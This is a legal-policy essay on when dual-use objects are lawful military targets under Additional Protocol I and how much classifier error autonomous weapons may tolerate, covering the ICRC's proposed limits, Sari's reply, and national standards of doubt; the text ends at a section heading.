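# How much misclassification of dual-use objects lawful autonomous targeting can tolerate

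## When a dual-use object may be attacked, and what counts as an error

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, divides objects in a war zone into military objectives, which an army may attack, and civilian objects, which it may not. Many of the things a modern society relies on are dual-use objects, meaning that they serve both civilians and soldiers. For example, a power station may supply an air-defence headquarters as well as homes, and a bridge may carry ammunition as well as commuters. Whether an army may attack a dual-use object depends on the object's military role, which can change from week to week and which the attacker usually has to infer from incomplete intelligence.

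Software can make some or all of that inference. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a stored description of the kind of thing it is to strike. A decision-support system only proposes or assesses targets, and people then decide whether to attack, which gives them at least a chance to catch a wrong label. The same classifier could be used in either system, but nobody reviews the individual target after an autonomous weapon is activated, so a wrong label in the field can lead to a strike. The main treaty on the conduct of hostilities gives no figure for how often such errors may happen.

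### The two-part test

That treaty is the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Additional Protocol I), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make "an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in whole or in part, must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is civilian.

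A weapons depot contributes by its nature, to take an example from the French military research institute IRSEM (2025). It is military because of what it is, even on a day when nobody draws on it. A bridge can contribute by its location, if its loss would cut enemy forces off from resupply; the example comes from Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a legal primer of July 2026. A storage tank that holds fuel for the enemy's forces contributes by its present use. Purpose means intended future use. A data centre might qualify on that ground if the enemy's army has a contract for its servers and has not yet switched them over, as Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu suggest in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). (The institute is a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, West Point.)

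Lawyers disagree about whether infrastructure can ever be military by nature. An expert manual on air and missile warfare classifies oil installations and main transport routes this way. Just Security rejects this and agrees with an International Law Association study group that a warehouse, refinery or power plant has no inherent military character and normally becomes a military objective through its use or purpose, both of which can lapse. The disagreement matters for autonomous weapons. If refineries were military by nature, a weapon would only have to recognise a refinery. If their status depends on use or purpose, two identical refineries can have opposite status, and a target profile based on appearance alone cannot distinguish them.

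An object that contributes to military action is a military objective only if attacking it would also offer a definite military advantage. Alcala and Nasu give the example of a server that stores sensitive military satellite imagery. The server contributes to military action, but if several other servers hold the same images, destroying this one may offer no definite military advantage, in which case it is not a military objective. An attacker can therefore correctly identify an object's military use and still misclassify it as a military objective. Pressure on the enemy government to negotiate does not count as a military advantage, according to Just Security, although an arbitral commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia once blurred the distinction between military and political advantage.

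Measuring an error rate requires first choosing a legal definition of a military objective, and states disagree about part of that definition. The United States reads "military action" to include a "war-sustaining" capability, so that oil installations whose exports pay for the enemy's war may be targets. Most states and commentators reject this reading because they consider the link between revenue and fighting too remote. A refinery might earn export income but supply no fuel to any army. A system that labels it a military objective is correct under the American reading and wrong under the majority one.

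### Why there is no middle category

Article 52(1) defines civilian objects as all objects that are not military objectives. Every object is therefore one or the other, and "dual-use" has no legal status. A power plant that supplies a command post is a military objective even if nearly all its output goes to households, provided an attack on it also offers a definite advantage. A plant that contributes nothing to military action stays civilian, even if it is vital to the national economy and is described as "critical" or "essential".

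*The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War*, a 2025 *Yale Law Journal* article by Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, sorts objects called dual-use into three groups. The first consists of objects that serve or could serve both civilians and armies from the start, such as bridges and airports. The second consists of civilian buildings that an armed group moves into, such as a block of flats with a weapons store in it. The third consists of civilian objects that help to support an armed force, including banks, bakeries and oil wells. The article argues that the label has done harm by creating a loosely bounded class of objects, including homes and schools, that armies feel free to strike. It argues that the label should have prompted caution, because it acknowledges that civilians depend on the object.

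The binary test applies to each object separately. An attacker may not declare an enemy's entire energy sector or transport network a military objective and attack its parts on that basis. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Military Objectives* reports that the International Criminal Court, in its 2014 *Katanga* judgment, held that commanders who want to target civilian objects of unclear nature must determine the military advantage for each one. This matters for autonomous weapons because a target profile describes a type of object, but the test must be applied to the particular object the sensor detects.

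A single site can contain several objects. In a fuel depot with separate tanks, only the tanks that hold military fuel can be military objectives, and the others remain civilian. If a warehouse has military equipment in one corner, however, the majority approach treats the whole building as the objective. A minority view, which the Just Security primer supports, limits the objective to the part in military use if the attacker can identify and strike that part alone. There is also disagreement over whether damage to the civilian rooms counts as collateral damage.

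### Why purpose is the least certain ground

An attacker can in principle observe an object's use but has to infer its purpose, which concerns what the enemy will do with it later. Mark Lattimer, who directs the Ceasefire Centre for Civilian Rights, finds "the greatest scope for ambiguity" in the purpose part of the definition. He points out in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) that the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* uses the phrase "intended or possible use in the future". "Possible" is a very weak condition, since almost any building with a roof could shelter troops.

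The Just Security primer sets a much higher standard. The attacker needs evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will put the object to military use. Speculation is not enough, nor is the fact that the object could be converted. The primer applies this standard to two warehouses of the Russian online retailer Wildberries, which Ukrainian drones reportedly struck on 18 July 2026, killing eight employees. President Zelensky replied to critics that the warehouses supplied components for drone production. The warehouses were in military use when the drones hit if they regularly passed parts to military users, but they were civilian if they only stocked ordinary electronics that the army might one day buy. These two cases could look the same from the air.

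Alcala and Nasu read purpose more broadly. They argue that design or latent military potential can make an object a military objective before anyone has shown military use. They apply this to satellites built to remove debris, powerful computers, and 3D printers in small workshops, which can switch from phone cases to drone frames when someone loads a different file. They add that nobody should presume such things to be targets, and that a commander must still assess both conditions in good faith. A machine that flags a civilian 3D-printing shop with no military customers might be right on their reading but would be wrong on the stricter one. The stricter reading is the safer guide for a machine, since nearly everything in a workshop has military potential. Even under that reading, testers would need to know what the enemy intended before they could score a system's judgments about purpose.

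### Four rules for the attacker

Distinction is the basic rule. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilian objects and military objectives and to direct operations only against the latter. The International Court of Justice has called it a "cardinal principle". It applies before any weighing of military gain against civilian harm, so no military gain can make it lawful to target a civilian object.

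Under Article 52(3), if it is doubtful whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is being used to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. The article gives places of worship, dwellings and schools as examples; power stations and bridges fit the rule less clearly. Jes Rynkeby Knudsen explains in the Lieber Institute's *Military Objectives by Location* (2024) that the presumption applies to objects that may be military only because of their use. On that reading, it does not directly protect against mistaken forecasts of future use, where protection would help most. According to the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in *Kordić* that the presumption guides the conduct of soldiers, while at a criminal trial the prosecution must prove that an object was civilian. How much doubt is enough to bar an attack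 is a separate question.

Under Article 57, the people who plan an attack or give the order for it must do "everything feasible" to verify that their target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* reproduces declarations that several states made about this wording when they joined the treaty. Algeria judges what is "feasible" by the circumstances, information and means available at the time. Austria treats the information actually available to the commander as decisive. A mistake is therefore not automatically a violation, since a commander who checked properly and was deceived may have acted lawfully. The duty to cancel is harder to apply to an autonomous weapon, because someone or something has to notice after activation that the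 target has changed.

Proportionality applies only once the target has passed the test of distinction. It forbids an attack that the attacker may expect to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". For infrastructure, the expected harm includes foreseeable effects elsewhere, such as a hospital or waterworks losing power when a substation burns. Some objects have further protection. With narrow exceptions, an attacker may not strike dams, dykes or nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. Another article protects food and water supplies that civilians need to survive.

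### States outside the Protocol

The Dutch list shows 175 parties to the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China, France and the United Kingdom. The newest is Andorra. The treaty took effect there on 19 December 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Notification to the Governments of the States parties to the Geneva Conventions* (2025). The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed in 1977 but never ratified. India, Israel and Türkiye are not on the list. The treaty therefore binds neither side in Iran's war with the United States and Israel.

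This has limited effect on the definition, because customary law, the rules that bind states through general practice accepted as law, contains the same two-part test and applies it to internal conflicts too. The ICRC reached that conclusion in its study of customary law, and Knudsen writes that Danish lawyers have found no convincing argument against it. The US manual follows the treaty wording closely. The International Law Association's study group saw no reason to think the definition gives states outside the treaty more latitude. Treaty and custom differ on narrower points, such as the war-sustaining argument and the protection of dams and nuclear stations, for which custom requires only "particular care".

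### Three ways to get it wrong

A strike can destroy a civilian object because the weapon hit the wrong target. For example, an attacker might correctly determine that one tank in a depot holds fuel for armoured vehicles, but the missile hits the next tank, which holds heating oil for a town. Bad coordinates, faulty guidance or a sensor that confuses two similar shapes could cause this. Better knowledge of what each tank was used for would not have prevented it.

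Misjudged use is a different failure, in which the weapon hits the building the attacker chose but the attacker was mistaken about what went on inside. On 20 March 2017, aircraft of the US-led coalition against the Islamic State group (ISIS) struck a three-storey building in the countryside near Raqqa, Syria. The coalition had identified it as an intelligence headquarters and weapons store, and maintained that only ISIS used it. Hathaway and colleagues recount that Human Rights Watch, after visiting the site and conducting more than a dozen interviews, found that the building was a former boarding school that had housed displaced families since 2011. It also found that the strike killed at least 40 civilians, 16 of them children. The coalition later admitted 40 civilian deaths and began to describe the target as a "militant multifunctional center".

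The Raqqa case also shows how the binary test can complicate a count of misclassified objects. Local residents said that ISIS did have some presence in the building. If that presence made an effective contribution to military action and the strike offered a definite advantage, the building was a military objective, and the fatal mistake was about how many civilians were inside, which is a question of proportionality. Otherwise, the coalition attacked a civilian object. The count would include the strike only in the second case, although the same people died either way.

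A correct judgment can become wrong before the strike. For example, an army stores shells in a factory in March and an analyst records this accurately, but the army moves out in April and the strike comes in May. Article 52(2) ties status to the circumstances at the time of the attack, so the factory is a civilian object again unless there is a reasonable basis for expecting the army to return. Just Security stresses that intelligence goes stale quickly in a long war. The risk grows with the time between the last check and the explosion. For an autonomous weapon, that time can include both the age of the data behind its target profile and the hours it spends searching.

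A system can also make the opposite mistake and pass over a real military objective. The attacker then loses an opportunity, but the mistake breaks no rule that protects civilians.

### From error rates to lawful targets

People often confuse three numbers used to assess how well a system classifies objects. The false positive rate is the share of civilian objects examined that the system labels military objectives. The base rate is the share of all objects examined that are military objectives. The share correct, which machine learning engineers call precision, is the proportion of objects labelled military objectives that are military objectives. If a weapon strikes everything it labels a military objective, the share correct is the proportion of its targets that pass the test of distinction.

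A system can find nearly every military objective and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. In an invented example, a region has 1,000 electricity substations, and 50 of them are military objectives, a base rate of 5%. The system finds 99% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950. It therefore flags about 50 substations correctly and 95 wrongly, so only 34% of the substations it flags are lawful targets.

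The same system sorts about 90% of all the substations correctly, and a sales brochure could truthfully give that figure. (A system that never flagged anything would score 95%.) The trouble comes from the base rate: there are 19 civilian substations for every military one, so even a modest rate of error among them swamps the correct finds. With b for the base rate, d for the share of real objectives that the system finds and f for the false positive rate, the relation is:

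share correct = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If 5% of the objects are military objectives and the system identifies 99% of those, the false positive rate must be below about 5.2% for most strikes to hit military objectives.

| False positive rate | Civilian substations flagged | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95 | 34% |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 84% |
| about 0.27% | 2 or 3 | 95% |

So for 95% of targets in this region to be lawful, the system must mislabel fewer than three in every thousand civilian substations.

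A system's false positive rate does not determine what share of the objects it flags are military objectives, because that share also depends on where the commander uses it. Suppose the commander sends the system with the 1% rate to a quiet rear area where only 10 of 1,000 substations are military objectives. It flags about 10 correctly and 10 wrongly, so half its strikes hit civilian objects. Near a front line where 500 of the 1,000 are military objectives, even the poor system with the 10% rate would be right 91% of the time. The commander has to estimate the proportion of military objectives in the area before the attack, from the same uncertain intelligence that made the system attractive.

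The arithmetic covers misjudged use well enough, but it leaves out a missile that strays onto a neighbouring building. It captures an out-of-date judgment only if the testers compare the label with the object's status at the moment of the strike. In the original region, the 1% system flags about 59 substations, and 84% of them are military objectives. If the army stops using 10 of its 50 substations before the weapons arrive, and starts using no others, that share drops to 67%, even though the system has mislabelled no additional objects.

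## The view that machines should not select dual-use objects at all

An army could avoid calculating how many false positives are acceptable by removing dual-use objects, such as substations, from the list of things an autonomous weapon may look for. The tolerable rate of misclassification would then be zero. Officers could still order an attack on a power station that supplies an air-defence headquarters, but one of them would have to choose that particular station and check where its electricity went.

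The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper for governments, makes a detailed legal case for such a limit. It covers autonomous weapons from landmines to some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike. It does not cover decision-support systems.

### The Red Cross argument

The ICRC starts from how objects gain and lose their status as military objectives. For example, a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective while it is carrying them, but destroying it at any other time is unlikely to offer a military advantage. When an object's status depends on its purpose, the clues to the enemy's intentions are subtle, and nobody could list them all.

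In the ICRC's view, a target profile cannot capture this because it describes a type of thing by features that a sensor can measure, such as shape, heat, speed or radar signature. That is good enough for some targets. For example, a profile for a class of enemy submarine is unlikely to match a merchant ship. But a profile for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over will also match similar trucks full of fleeing civilians, because it doesn't include who is inside or why.

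Proponents also argue that people must make the legal judgments, because states and armed groups are abstract entities and the law has to work through people. Article 57 addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but insists that people decide whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful.

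Since nobody intervenes after activation, people can make these judgments only beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that began at activation, even if the weapon circled for hours before it found a target. It cites a landmine treaty that similarly applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Whoever activates the weapon must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful throughout the whole area and period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is feasible only if few outcomes are possible, so the ICRC concludes that the weapon may look only for objects whose classification will probably stay the same until the strike. A tank meets that condition, but a substation that supplies a barracks this week may not.

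This is a very strict standard. In the invented region of 1,000 substations, even the best system in the table flagged two or three civilian ones, and a commander who knew this would expect the weapon to strike them. In a parallel case, the ICRC would call an attack indiscriminate if someone activated a weapon against a type of troop carrier in a place where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. Taken literally, that forbids the attack whenever the user can foresee false positives, even if 95% of the targets are lawful. Elsewhere in the paper, the ICRC is less strict and asks users to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". It does not translate either phrase into a rate.

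### What a limit to objectives "by nature" would exclude

The ICRC wants a new treaty to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". It writes that with any other kind of target, users will find it "difficult, if not impossible" to be sure of striking only military objectives, but it stops short of saying that existing law bans such attacks. It adds that a rigorous legal review of a new weapon should already lead to many of the limits it proposes.

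The proposal would make current military practice law. The ICRC's 2026 edition of the paper notes that armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent, and warns that these constraints are loosening. In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to open treaty negotiations based on the existing draft text, with some additions.

Under this view, an autonomous weapon could not select a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, even when a pilot could lawfully bomb it. The ICRC lists such a bridge among its examples of objects that are not military by nature, along with a hill and a hotel that houses troops. The paper does not name power stations, but the same reasoning applies to any that serve the public, because such a station becomes a military objective only through its use or purpose.

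The ICRC's wording has a gap because lawyers disagree about whether infrastructure can be military by nature. A government that considered refineries and railway lines military by nature could sign a treaty with this wording and still send autonomous weapons after them. The ICRC's examples of objectives by nature are all military equipment: weapons, military radars, tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets and warships. Negotiators who wanted to rule out infrastructure as a target would need to put a list like that in the treaty or exclude infrastructure by name.

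Another ICRC proposal would narrow the gap by confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and by limiting the area, duration and number of strikes. A refinery with a civilian night shift would fail the first condition, however the law classifies the refinery.

The exclusion allows for imperfect machines. The ICRC claims only that the risk of hitting a civilian object is lower for tanks and radars than for other targets. It acknowledges that something other than the intended target may trigger any autonomous weapon, and that this is more likely in complicated surroundings. Its approach therefore sets a tolerance of zero for dual-use objects, by keeping the weapon away from them, but gives no figure for the objects the weapon may still target.

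### Judgment and discretion

The legal scholar Elliot Winter makes a related argument, that machines can recognise objects but cannot judge them. Recognising a tank is nearly enough to establish that it is a military objective, but an attacker who recognises a bridge still has to decide whether destroying it would offer a definite military advantage. That could depend on whether another crossing ten kilometres upstream is still standing, or whether the attacker's own troops will need this one next week. A camera over the river cannot show either. The argument rests on what machines lack at present, so it weakens if they come to handle such questions well.

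A different objection would apply even to a machine that never misclassified anything. Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, argue that autonomous weapons are unlawful because of how they reach a result. They regard modern warfare as an exercise of executive power by states against individuals, and conclude that basic principles of administrative law should govern it, chiefly the duty to exercise proper discretion. Broadly speaking, this duty requires an official who has a power to choose to consider the case at hand, and not mechanically apply a rule fixed in advance. An autonomous weapon applies criteria that someone fixed before the case arose. Lieblich's talk on the same argument, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, describes more familiar "instrumental" objections, which predict that the machines will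 fail to meet standards such as distinction and will do more harm than good. The argument from discretion does not depend on that prediction.

*Programmed to Obey* (2025), an article in a Columbia University human rights law journal, also argues against autonomous weapons that follow the rules better than people do. The law permits force against a lawful target but does not require it, and the article regards the human capacity to go beyond the letter of the law as central to the regulation of war. This argument is especially strong for dual-use objects. A commander may be entitled to destroy a power station in January but decide against it because it also heats a city, whereas a weapon that strikes whatever matches its profile cannot make that decision.

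These arguments would prohibit more than the ICRC wants. If the law requires discretion over each strike, ships may not defend themselves with guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which navies have done since the early 1980s. One answer is that the captain exercises discretion by switching the gun on. That seems adequate for missiles, since no one would want to spare an incoming missile. It is much less convincing for power stations, because the reasons for restraint differ between plants, and a commander who does not know which plant the weapon will select cannot weigh them.

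### Sari's reply

Aurel Sari criticizes the ICRC's reasoning at length in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a University of Exeter working paper. Sari divides the duty to verify into four parts. The attacker must gather information about the object and its surroundings, assess how reliable that information is, and decide whether the facts make the object a military objective (legal characterization). Finally, the attacker must confirm that the object about to be struck is the one considered in the first three steps, which Sari calls individuation.

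In a conventional operation, many people share this work. Under NATO's procedure, staff find a possible target, compile a folder of intelligence on it and check the sources. In a validation review, which may happen weeks before the strike, reviewers then consider whether the target, as the folder describes it, is a lawful military objective. Only positive identification, immediately before the attack, links that description to a physical object on the ground, and in Sari's view the attacker has not fully met the duty until then.

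Sari bases this on the wording of Article 57, which requires the attacker to verify "the objectives to be attacked", not the category they belong to. An attacker can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. The case law is consistent with this reading. In the *Strugar* case, over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not accept the bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

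An autonomous weapon finds its target after activation, but the ICRC wants the user to complete every legal assessment before then, when there is no particular object to confirm. Sari argues that this leaves the ICRC with two options. It can maintain that people must make all the legal determinations before activation, in which case no autonomous weapon could comply with the law, because part of verification always comes later. Or it can give up the claim that nobody may ever delegate a legal assessment to a machine. Lieblich and Benvenisti accept that no autonomous weapon could comply, but the ICRC and most states do not.

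Sari also doubts that the ICRC can separate technical tasks from legal ones. A weapon that senses an object and compares it with a profile, to a level of confidence that someone has set, is gathering information and assessing its reliability, and Article 57 requires the attacker to do both. Although the article addresses people, Sari finds nothing in it that dictates which instruments they may use. A system that does not fire when its confidence is below a suitable level implements the rule of doubt, whether or not it can experience doubt.

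On this view, the duty to do everything feasible requires people to take part in the checks if they could feasibly carry them out with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. Sari would allow an army to delegate all four parts if involving people would take so long that the military advantage disappeared. The system would still have to verify targets to the required standard, and the military benefit of relying on it would have to outweigh the likely humanitarian harm.

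The dilemma is strong but perhaps not conclusive. A commander can verify something about every member of a set without having seen any of them. If the commander has established before launch that only enemy air-defence radars emit a certain signal, each radar the weapon finds already has a legal classification. The weapon only has to detect it, which the ICRC could reasonably call a technical task. Sari's objection is much stronger when the target profile also fits objects that are not military objectives. If nine out of ten objects that fit the profile are military objectives, the commander has verified only that proportion before launch, and nobody has verified the tenth object. Either that object makes the attack unlawful, or the law tolerates some errors of this kind and the machine may make the final check. The ICRC's argument therefore works best for targets whose military status hardly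 anyone disputes.

### A radar, a howitzer and a substation

Sari compares two weapons to show how the division of labour can vary. The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, flies to a set area and circles there, searching for radar emissions. It compares each signal with a stored library of known hostile air-defence systems and dives on the radar if it finds a match. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the weapon aborts the attack. The operator has decided in advance that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, and the weapon recognises them by the emission that defines the category. It also attacks as soon as it confirms the match, so there is no long interval between identifying the radar and striking it.

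The other weapon resembles the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. Rafael says the bomb's software uses deep learning to model the characteristics of a target type before the strike, then matches them against its camera images. In standard use, the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled howitzers, ranks what it finds and tracks the chosen object until impact. This weapon relies on learned features as substitutes for the legally relevant ones, so its reliability depends on how closely the two correspond. If it also adjusted its own profiles or confidence thresholds, it would start changing the operator's legal decision instead of applying it.

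Both of Sari's cases concern military equipment. The table adds a third, hypothetical weapon that uses the same kind of camera to search for substations in military use.

| Part of verification | Harpy | SPICE-250-type weapon | Weapon seeking substations in military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Senses radar emissions | Searches the area with a camera | Camera shows the substation but not its customers |
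| Assessing reliability | Compares the signal with a stored library | Compares the image with learned features | A good match shows only that the object is a substation |
| Legal characterization | Operator, before launch, for all hostile air-defence radars | Operator, before launch, for the chosen types of equipment | Operator cannot do it for substations as a class |
| Confirming the individual object | The defining emission | Learned features, then tracking | Easy, since a substation stays where it is |

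A howitzer is hard to find and may drive away, but its status is rarely in question once the weapon has found it. With a substation, which is easy to find, the difficulty is determining its status. The operator cannot settle this in advance for substations as a category, because most of them are civilian. The operator could approve the narrower category of "substations that supply the enemy's air defences", but a camera cannot recognise which substations belong to it.

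If nothing in a substation's appearance is connected with its military use, the weapon will flag military and civilian substations at the same rate. In the formula for the share correct, d then equals f, and the share falls to b, the base rate. In the region where 5% of substations were military objectives, 19 out of every 20 strikes would hit civilian ones. Training the classifier to recognise substations more accurately would not change that proportion. Clues such as sandbags, guards or a military cable would help to the extent that they are correlated with military use.

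The Harpy's advantage also does not apply to every radar. An airport radar that sometimes feeds data to the enemy's air-defence network would emit the same signal whether the feed was on or off, so a weapon that detected only the signal could not distinguish the two cases.

### Narrower grounds for the same limit

Even if Sari is right that armies may delegate legal assessments, Sari's conditions rule out most autonomous attacks on fixed infrastructure. One condition is that people must do the checking where they feasibly can and would do it better. An army has a reason to send a Harpy after radars whose positions it does not know, but it usually knows where the power stations are. Analysts can study each one before launch, using intercepted messages, network maps and informants as well as pictures. The Danish military manual, which Sari cites, calls for several types of intelligence on a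 target, preferably independent of one another, and a bomb with a single camera cannot provide that. If the analysts then approve particular substations and load their coordinates, people rather than the weapon have selected the targets.

Proportionality creates a further obstacle. Sari argues that nobody can assess the expected civilian harm until the specific target is known, so when a weapon selects the target, the assessment has to wait until after activation. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon can send its data back to a person, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, which lawyers almost universally regard as beyond current systems. Or the army can program it to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. A power station that also serves homes always presents such a risk, because its loss would cut off their supply. A weapon that followed the third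 course properly would never attack one, so the result would be the same as under the ICRC's exclusion.

The rule of doubt leads to a similar conclusion. Sari would let a machine apply the rule through a confidence threshold, but the threshold has to apply to confidence that the object has a military use. A classifier may assign a 99% probability that an object is a substation without any evidence about who uses the electricity. A weapon with only a camera would therefore almost never have grounds to fire.

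These reasons justify a narrower rule than the ICRC's, because sensors can sometimes observe the military use of a dual-use object directly. For example, an officer might choose a bridge, confirm that civilians have stopped using it, and send a loitering munition to strike when enemy tanks drive onto it. The weapon determines only the timing of the strike. Under the draft text that states are negotiating, a system is not an autonomous weapon when the people planning the attack determine the specific target, so this one would probably fall outside the rules. The ICRC's definition probably does include it, since sensor data trigger the strike, and limiting targets to military objectives by nature would forbid the attack. Yet tanks on a bridge are far better evidence of military use than the outline of a substation. A rule based on whether the weapon's sensors can detect the military use itself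 could allow the strike on the bridge and still prohibit strikes on the substations.

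## The view that the attacker needs reasonable certainty, not a fixed error rate

Autonomous weapons and pilots can both misidentify a column of lorries as tanks. A pilot's mistake does not in itself violate the law of war if the pilot acted honestly and after proper checks. Some lawyers would judge the use of autonomous weapons in the same way. The people who plan or decide on the attack must check as far as is feasible and have good reason to believe that the target is a military objective. On this view, no single error rate separates lawful from unlawful use.

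### The choice of "everything feasible"

In 1973 the ICRC, which prepared the drafts of Additional Protocol I, offered governments two versions of the duty to verify. One provided that planners "shall ensure" the correct identification of military objectives. The other required them only to "take all reasonable steps to ensure" it. Sari traces the debate through the conference records. At a meeting in 1971, experts had already complained that such a duty would be too heavy for commanders who lacked the information to be certain. The United Kingdom preferred "reasonable steps" because it considered an absolute obligation unrealistic. Belgium placed precautions in attack among what civil law calls obligations of means, as distinct from obligations of result. A doctor, for example, owes a patient competent treatment but not a cure. The conference settled on a duty to do "everything feasible".

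Several states have defined feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. These circumstances include the danger to a reconnaissance team and competing demands on a small fleet of drones. The duty is therefore heavier for an army with good surveillance than for one without it, but every army must try to gather information about its targets. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, adds that commanders should press analysts on how confident they are and why.

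An error rate measures results, but the duty to verify concerns conduct, so the rate alone does not show whether an attacker complied. An army might meet the duty by making every check it could, even if its weapon still hit a civilian object once in every 20 strikes. A commander whose weapon erred only once in 100 strikes could breach the duty by skipping a two-minute look at a map of the power grid that would have caught the error.

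Charles Trumbull, a law professor who used to advise the US State Department, applies this reasoning to machines in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), a post on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. He writes that the law requires attackers to make reasonable, good-faith assessments of the information they have or reasonably should have, and does not hold them strictly liable for harm to civilians. Ignorance is therefore no excuse when it results only from a failure to check.

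Criminal law is more lenient. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* (Articles of War), Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, explains that the statute of the International Criminal Court punishes attacks on civilian objects only if the attacker acted with intent and knowledge, so a mistake of fact excludes liability if it negates either. Cox concludes that a violation of distinction requires positive knowledge that the target is civilian. That is too narrow an account of what the law requires of armies, and Cox accepts that failing to take precautions can be a lesser violation. His test would also work poorly for autonomous weapons, because a commander may know from trials that a weapon will hit some civilian substations without knowing that any particular substation is civilian.

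### How much doubt prevents an attack

When checking leaves doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the rule of doubt applies, but the treaty's drafters never settled how much doubt triggers it. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, found that delegates debated an exception for places where opposing troops were in contact, and rejected amendments that would have spelled out when the presumption about persons ends. National manuals have mostly repeated the treaty with small changes. Arthur van Coller's survey in *Redefining Doubt*, published in Articles of War, shows that a doubtful object must be "considered", "presumed", "assumed" or "regarded" as civilian, depending on the country. Of the manuals he quotes, only the British one specifies how strong the doubt must be.

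Sari's wider comparison, which also covers what attackers must believe, yields five standards.

| Source | Standard | Natural reading as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC Commentary (1987) | Even "slight doubt" obliges planners to seek more information | None, though it points towards near-certainty |
| United Kingdom | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt" | None |
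| Norway | "More likely than not" a lawful target | Above 50% |
| France and Spain | "Reasonable certainty" | None, though presumably well above 50% |
| United States | An honest belief held in good faith, not "mere speculation" | None |

Only Norway's standard converts directly into a number, which refers to the probability that this particular object is a military objective, given everything the attacker knows. If a weapon strikes whatever it flags and the commander has no other information, that probability equals the share of its flags that are correct. In the invented region of 1,000 substations, the system with the 10% false positive rate would fail Norway's test because only 34% of its flags are correct. The system with the 1% rate would pass there, at 84%, but fail in the quiet rear area, where only half its flags are correct.

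On its own, Norway's threshold is very permissive. An army could satisfy it on every strike and still find that 49 of 100 targets had been civilian. The duty to take feasible precautions also applies and should prevent many of those errors.

Critics call the ICRC's "slight doubt" unrealistic because some doubt nearly always remains in war. The criticism is fair if slight doubt bars an attack. But the passage, which Voss quotes at length, mainly instructs planners to keep looking, by calling for additional information and, if necessary, ordering further reconnaissance. Voss notes that collecting more may not be feasible, and the passage does not specify how much doubt is acceptable then. A loitering munition could follow the instruction by circling again or sending an image to an analyst. A weapon that can do neither would have to hold its fire whenever further checking might resolve a doubt.

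The British standard of substantial doubt is harder to apply to a machine. If a system is right 84% of the time, each object it flags has a 16% chance of being civilian, and two competent officers could disagree about whether that is substantial. The manual adds that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. Schmitt and Schauss observe that military factors therefore help determine how much doubt counts as substantial. A commander might have to refrain from attacking because of a 16% chance on a quiet day, but not when the object seems to be directing fire at British soldiers.

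"Reasonable certainty" sounds more exacting. The French manual uses it to define positive identification, which staff must make when they analyse a target and again before any engagement. US forces adopted a similar standard at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Schmitt and Schauss warn against treating these standards as proof of what the law requires, because governments often restrain their forces more than the law does. In 2013, for example, the United States adopted a policy requiring "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

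The classification of states is also unstable. In Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, the legal scholar Adil Haque put Spain among the states for which any doubt prevents an attack and grouped France with the United Kingdom. Sari relies on more recent French and Spanish manuals. A manufacturer that sold the same weapon to several allies could not assume that they would all accept the same level of doubt, or that any of them would keep the current wording of its manual.

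### Good faith in the American manual

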